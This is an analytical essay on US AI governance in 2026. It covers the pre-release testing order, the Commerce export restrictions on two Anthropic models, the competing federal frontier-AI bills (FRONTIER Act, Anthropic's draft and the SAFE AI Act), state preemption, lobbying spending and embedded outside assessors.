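Before Trump's order, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, already had voluntary agreements with major developers to test unreleased models for dangers involving cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the Biden administration set up this testing to mirror the safety institutes abroad. Trump's officials inherited a working arrangement, but the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) considers the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing before release.

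The White House nearly issued that order in May but abruptly withdrew the draft when technology executives had already assembled for the signing ceremony, according to Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026) in *New AI Executive Order*. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* attributes the withdrawal to concerns that the order could make American AI less competitive. Officials had considered a 90-day review period, but the version Trump signed on June 2 allows up to 30 days.

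Under the scheme, the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA develop benchmarks, some of them classified, to determine which models are capable enough to be covered (Roll Call, 2026). A developer of such a model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners." The developer and the agencies can choose these partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can strengthen their defenses early.

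Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing or preclearance requirement for new models. Lawyers still doubted that the largest companies could comfortably refuse. Mondaq warned in an analysis of the order that participation might be almost compulsory in practice, because a company that stayed out could attract national security scrutiny and damage its reputation.

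### The export directive of June 12

Ten days later the Commerce Department restricted two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, without any new licensing law. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before it exported or transferred the models or gave any foreign national access to them. The requirement applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic responded by switching off both models for all customers, presumably because it could not reliably check everyone's nationality.

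Accounts of the government's reasons differ somewhat. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that Lutnick feared use by military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia. Anthropic understood the concern to be a possible way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for certain cybersecurity tasks. According to Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic called the problem narrow and complained that the government had not given it detailed written support for its position. The two explanations are compatible, since a foreign intelligence service would obviously benefit from such a weakness. But without the technical evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether the response was proportionate.

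Export law normally governs the transfer of sensitive technology, but Lutnick applied it to people merely using a model. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this unprecedented and reported that it raised legal questions. No court had to resolve those questions. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, Commerce first authorized release to particular trusted partners and then withdrew the directive on June 30, after 18 days.

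In a statement quoted by EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to "block unsafe deployments" through a transparent, fair statutory process grounded in technical facts. This proposal went further than the three state laws, none of which lets a regulator stop a release. Federal policy did not move in that direction in the following months. The accord AI companies signed at the White House in September added outside auditors but gave the government no new authority to block a model.

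### What moved policy

In the military dispute, Anthropic's restraint moved policy mainly in the direction the company opposed. Governments in the earlier cases pressed companies to take more precautions than they wanted to, but here the US government pressed a company to take fewer and penalized it for refusing. The Pentagon first acted as a buyer that did not want a supplier deciding which missions its software could serve, then turned to powers meant for national security threats. If the appeals court's ruling survives, any company selling AI to the military will have to consider that an openly stated limit could get it excluded from the supply chain.

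Anthropic may not have caused the "any lawful use" policy. Hegseth applied it to every AI contract and might have wanted it regardless. The negotiations with Anthropic had started months before his January memo, so the timing fits either explanation.

In the Mythos episode, the model's capabilities seem to have mattered more than Anthropic's decision to restrict it. Cooper and colleagues write that the June order followed reports that frontier models could find and exploit software flaws at scale. The order selects models by cyber ability and puts security agencies in charge of the benchmarks. The export directive is an even clearer example. Commerce acted against a model that Anthropic had already released with safeguards it considered good enough, so the government was demanding more caution than the company had shown.

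Anthropic's restraint probably influenced the form of the June order. The company had briefed officials first, then given Mythos only to selected defenders. The order set out much the same sequence, with access for the government first and then for trusted partners. The resemblance suggests copying but does not prove it, since giving defenders a head start is a fairly obvious idea and CAISI was already testing models before release. The government's interest in American competitiveness helps explain why the scheme was short and voluntary.

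The events of these months are close to a controlled comparison because they involved the same administration and the same company. Officials welcomed Anthropic's caution over Mythos, which gave them early use of a powerful model and kept it from adversaries for a time, but they punished the company for its caution over surveillance and weapons, which limited what they could do themselves. Personal and political hostility also contributed to the military dispute, but it did not stop the White House from talking to Amodei about Mythos in April.

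### Goodwill and evidence

This kind of restraint depends heavily on the goodwill of one company. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors that had never raised its concerns. Once one of them took over the work, Anthropic's two limits did not apply to the military's use of the replacement. Anthropic could also have dropped the limits at any time, as it had dropped most of its other restrictions on military use during the negotiations. Its decision about Mythos was equally temporary, and a competitor with a similar model could have started selling it the next day without breaking any federal law.

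Some people object to such restraint even when it works. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief supporting the government, accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argued that a supplier of critical technology should not keep control over lawful military uses. The argument has some force, since voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. But it better supports choosing another supplier, which Anthropic had offered to make easy, than penalizing the company's dealings with everyone else.

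On the other hand, Anthropic's choices gave the government early information about Mythos. Nobody outside the company had used the model before April, so officials could learn what it could do only from Anthropic or after it went on sale. Anthropic briefed them before then, which gave them time to prepare. Other developers would probably have built comparable models before long, but the government might then have discovered the problem through an attack.

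Two years of use under the limits, with consistent praise from government customers, also suggested that the military could work with those limits. Amodei told officials by email where Anthropic, which built the model, thought it was likely to fail. A signal of the kind Denicolò described can help only a government that lacks a fact, as the White House did about Mythos. The evidence didn't change the Pentagon's position because its main objection was to a private company making the decision at all, which evidence about cost or reliability could not address.

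The government also gets evidence of this kind only when the company holding it is willing to share it. Under the June order, a developer can still decline to let officials test a model before release. After the June 12 directive, a developer that declines would at least have to consider that the Commerce Department might restrict the model after release.

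## The contest over a US federal law in 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic called for a law that would let the US government block dangerous AI models through a fair process. By late November, members of Congress had made two proposals for a federal law and Anthropic had made one. All three would have outsiders check developers' work. They differ on who may do the checking, how easily the government could stop a model, who could tighten the rules later, and whether the laws in California, New York and Illinois would stay in force.

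### The three proposals

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat to support overriding state AI laws. He persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who wrote that the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her, according to LawAI, a legal research group. In early June they released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed but thought it would do more harm than good as written, because it would override so much state law.

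On July 23 Obernolte introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* shows that the bill went to two House committees and lists it as pending in one of them, Energy and Commerce.

On October 16, Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft, which the company had been showing to a few congressional offices. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of a third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). None of the three had become law by early December.

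| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | SAFE AI Act outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | Yearly audits, plus licensed verifiers for the biggest developers | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves | An outside check on companies' work |
| Stopping a model | The commerce secretary can issue an emergency order | The Commerce Department must persuade a federal court | "Targeted emergency authority" |
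| New rules | Commerce sets and updates minimum requirements | Commerce cannot set standards for evaluators or for safety | "Built to adapt" as technology changes |
| State laws | Overrides those on transparency, audits and incident reports | Overrides the same kinds, and state orders to suspend a model | States may go further |
| Status, December 2026 | In committee | Company draft, with a revision promised | Bill text still to come |

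### Who would check the developers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) provides for two kinds of outside check. Under the first, which closely follows the Illinois law, a large developer hires an auditor every year to check whether it has followed its own safety framework. The bill defines "large" mainly by spending, covering companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and had more than $50 million in revenue. A well-funded laboratory with few customers could therefore be covered by the bill but exempt from most duties under California's law, which has a $500 million revenue threshold.

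The second check has no equivalent in the state laws. It applies to developers that have spent at least $10 billion and had more than $5 billion in revenue over three years, and it works as follows:

1. An organization that wants to be a verifier shows a new under secretary of commerce that it is independent of the AI industry and submits its methods for approval.
2. The developer hires a licensed verifier and gives it access to staff, systems and unredacted records, including those on models used only inside the company.
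3. At least every six months, the verifier reports to the government and the developer at the same time.
4. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the verifier has another seven to judge whether that is enough.
5. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

The verifier judges whether the company's precautions are adequate, whereas the Illinois auditor only checks whether the company took the precautions it had promised. Under the bill, precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If verifiers only compared expected values, a model worth $500 billion to society could pass despite a 10 percent chance of a $1 trillion disaster, because the expected loss would be only $100 billion. How strict the test was in practice would depend largely on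 the methods the under secretary approved.

A verifier would lose its license if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to act. This gives it a reason to be strict, but lawsuits would add little pressure because a victim would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The bill also sets no specific penalty for a developer that ignores a poor assessment, although the under secretary could require some corrections by regulation.

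Anthropic's draft would also require evaluators, who would have to report an imminent risk within the same 72 hours. A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The draft would not require evaluators to be licensed. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, quotes Bullock's prediction that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price. Verifiers under the FRONTIER Act would also have a reason to offer lenient audits, since developers would choose them too, but they could lose their licenses, and therefore their business, for doing so.

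A practical weakness of licensing is that the government can only approve methods that somebody has developed. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law in June, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objected that the blueprint's most important requirements, including audits, relied on methods that did not yet exist. The FRONTIER Act allows for this by starting the verification duty one year after Commerce licenses the first verifier with room for a client. If no applicant qualified, the duty would never start. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argued that licensing would help produce the missing tests, because a licensed industry would attract the money and talent to invent them.

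### How the government could stop a model

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary order a developer to withdraw a dangerous model. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary could skip this if the danger was too urgent. For example, if the Commerce Department learned that a newly released model could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, the secretary could order the developer to withdraw it that day.

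The order would last up to 45 days. The developer could demand a hearing within the department, where the secretary would have to justify the order. Courts could hear constitutional objections right away but could not otherwise review the order until the secretary replaced it with a final one. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after making a new finding of danger. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully violated an order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

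Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to take the same evidence to a federal judge. The risk would have to be imminent and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. It would also have to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Hashim reports that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

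Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and that the law should guard against its abuse. He wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over workplace hazards, and agreed that the bar should not be so high that the government never used the power. Mowshowitz (2026), who reproduced the reply at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, took the risk of abuse seriously but thought the government should be able to stop a model first and argue about it afterward, because some AI disasters could not be undone.

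The argument about abuse is stronger than it would have been a year earlier. A federal judge had found that officials punished Anthropic for criticizing them, and in June the Commerce Department had restricted two of the company's models. Anthropic said the department did not give it detailed written evidence to support the restrictions. A judge might have demanded that evidence before customers lost access. But a law could protect companies from a hostile administration without giving the court a one-sided list of harms to consider, and the risk of abuse does not justify letting evaluators certify themselves.

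The FRONTIER Act has its own limits on executive power. Each order would need a stated basis and conditions for lifting it, and Congress would receive a copy within three days. Officials, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through such an order. An official who cited a different reason, such as foreign espionage, could still use other laws, so the bill might not have prevented either of the government's actions against Anthropic in 2026.

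Anthropic's draft may not have prevented them either. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft bars any other agency or official from suspending a model. But Cimino said it would not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. If he is right, the draft would restrain the government most when it acted on safety, and would leave it the powers it had already used against Anthropic.

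### Who could tighten the rules

Under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary would have to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. This would address a weakness of the California law, which lets a developer reduce its legal duties by rewriting its framework. A company could still revise its framework, but it could not go below the federal minimum.

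Under the bill, the under secretary may raise, but not lower, the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending that determine which companies and models the law covers. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, those models would fall outside the law until Congress amended it.

Anthropic's draft is more rigid because the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Since the draft would also override state laws on the subject, only Congress could strengthen the rules. Hashim found this indefensible because Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark had recently said AI might be fully able to improve itself within a year. But he thought the draft had better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment, and the risks of automated AI research.

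The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft both use the figures of 50 people and $1 billion, which also appear in California's SB 53. The figures were a compromise in California in 2025, and each new drafter has had a reason to copy them. Cimino said Anthropic took them directly from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them.

### What would happen to state laws

The June draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but only for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act is narrower but has no expiry date. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers covering disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children, and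 apply laws that do not single out developers.

The sponsors evidently intend to preempt existing state laws, even though the word "new" could suggest that those laws would survive. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The bill gives no separate starting date for preemption, so preemption would presumably take effect on enactment. Developers would not have to publish a federal framework for another year, and until then the largest companies might have no legal duty to have one.

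Once in force, the federal duties would be stronger in several respects than those they replaced. Companies would have to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody was hurt, which California does not require. They could be fined up to $1 million for each day of a violation. State attorneys general could sign up to receive companies' reports and could sue under the federal law, though a federal lawsuit over the same violation would put theirs on hold. But states would lose the power to go further later, as Illinois did when it added audits to California's text.

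The SAFE AI Act would let states keep their power to regulate AI. Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling," and Maloy, a Utah Republican, said it would leave room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. This makes the proposal attractive to safety groups but denies industry the single set of rules it most wants from a federal law. Cimino observed that some members of Congress have deep reservations about passing any AI law that does not limit regulation. The sponsors would have to find a majority without those members or bargain away the states' power to set their own rules, which is what distinguishes their proposal.

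### Anthropic's draft and its public position

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it wrote that the law would "formalize practices" that it and many other companies already followed. Anthropic (2026) asked for more in its *Advanced AI Framework* of June 2026, proposing that developers of the most capable models test them for catastrophic risks, engage external evaluators, disclose the results and be accountable to the government. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted state rules to stay in place unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as the company's own proposal. The Next Web ran the headline *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

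Each of these ideas appears in the October draft. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented the framework's proposals, while Cimino added that it did not include everything the company would ultimately like in law. Critics objected to the details, saying the draft provided for evaluators without standards and a blocking power that would be very hard to use. Calvin thought the draft would probably make it harder than it is now for a court to restrict a dangerous model, because it would also stop state courts and legislatures from doing so.

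The draft also fell short of Anthropic's own February safety policy, which recommended letting third parties assess a developer's case for safety. Under the draft, the only third party that could bind a developer was a judge, and only in an emergency.

Anthropic answered the criticism within days. Cimino said the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it. He wanted any preemption to be "narrow, even scalpel-like," and said the new version would make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He was less specific about the court procedure, promising continued dialogue.

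A company can ask for regulation partly to avoid something stricter, as DuPont did with the ozone treaty, and Hashim warned that a weak federal law could prevent a stronger one later. Anthropic may have been more concerned with protecting itself from a government that had already mistreated it, as Hashim and Mowshowitz both thought. Either motive would produce much the same text, so the promised revision should reveal more about the company's motives than the explanations do. If Anthropic accepts licensed evaluators and a faster blocking power while keeping strong protection against political abuse, the defensive motive will seem more likely.

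### Lobbying and election money

AI companies and their investors have also tried to influence the law through election spending. Leading the Future, a political fund set up to promote a single national policy in place of state rules, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards and opposes overriding state laws without a strong federal standard.

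Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who helps lead Public First Action, also heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. In June, he called the preemption in Obernolte and Trahan's draft a "generational mistake," and Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Four months later, Anthropic was circulating a draft that would override some of the same laws. The company can say it always accepted preemption in exchange for a strong federal standard, but its critics did not think the draft contained one.

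Opponents of regulation have not got what they wanted from their spending either. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* described a year in which they disrupted executive orders, attempted sweeping preemption and tried to delay a federal framework until time ran out. During that period, New York enacted its safety law and the Illinois legislature passed a bill requiring audits. By December 2026 Congress had passed neither a broad ban on state AI laws nor a federal safety standard. The lack of a law hurts the opponents less, though, because delay suits those who want no federal rules.

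This money makes companies' safety commitments harder to interpret, because the public commitments don't disclose political spending or lobbying. A developer can keep every promise it has made about testing while its executives or investors pay to defeat legislators who would require it. It can also support such legislators and then ask them for a weaker bill.

### Assessors inside the companies

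While these proposals were under discussion, Anthropic and OpenAI let outside assessors work inside their companies. Anthropic announced its arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* on October 15, the day before Politico published the draft bill. The company said six staff members of METR, the nonprofit that had reviewed its Risk Reports, now had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

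OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison fits their access but not their authority, because bank examiners work for the government and a bank cannot send them away, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. Redactions can also matter a good deal, as they did in METR's November assessment of Anthropic. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would have a legal right to the records, and its unredacted findings would go straight to the government.

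The assessors arrived when legislation was already under way. Illinois had made audits compulsory from 2028, the FRONTIER Act had been before Congress since July, and the White House accord in September had included a promise of outside auditors. These companies were therefore preparing for a requirement they could foresee, much as multinationals once did for the Kyoto Protocol.

Even so, the arrangements could make a mandate easier to pass and to apply. The main practical objection to compulsory audits is that too few people know how to do them. Assessors who spend months inside a developer can learn which records they need, which tests are informative and how to protect trade secrets. METR could cite that experience when applying for a federal license. If two leading developers can admit outsiders and keep releasing models, it is also harder for others to argue that audits would be unworkable.

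The arrangements could equally weaken the demand for a mandate. In the experiments on voluntary programs, support for regulation fell most when the whole industry took part. The few AI developers that matter could all hire assessors within a year, and a legislator might then see little need for a licensing system. Or Congress might require audits but copy the existing terms, which let the developer negotiate the scope and control the redactions. That would codify the industry's current practice as the standard for everyone.

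So far the evidence points more toward a weak mandate than toward no mandate. Both companies had asked for federal audit requirements in June, before they admitted the assessors, so they do not seem to be using the assessors to avoid such requirements altogether. But Anthropic's draft left out the licensing that would let a regulator control who qualifies. The accord and the assessors also did not satisfy every legislator. Jacobs introduced her outline in November by saying that "no industry gets to police itself."

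Several later events would help settle the question. If lobbyists cite the assessors as a reason to drop licensing from the FRONTIER Act, or legislators give that reason for voting against it, the arrangements will have helped forestall a stronger law. If the companies support a legal right of access and unredacted reports to the government, the arrangements will have helped prepare for a stronger law. A few years in which Congress abandoned the subject would be especially revealing, because a developer that kept its assessors on the same terms during that time, even after they had published something damaging, would probably have wanted them without the prospect of a law.
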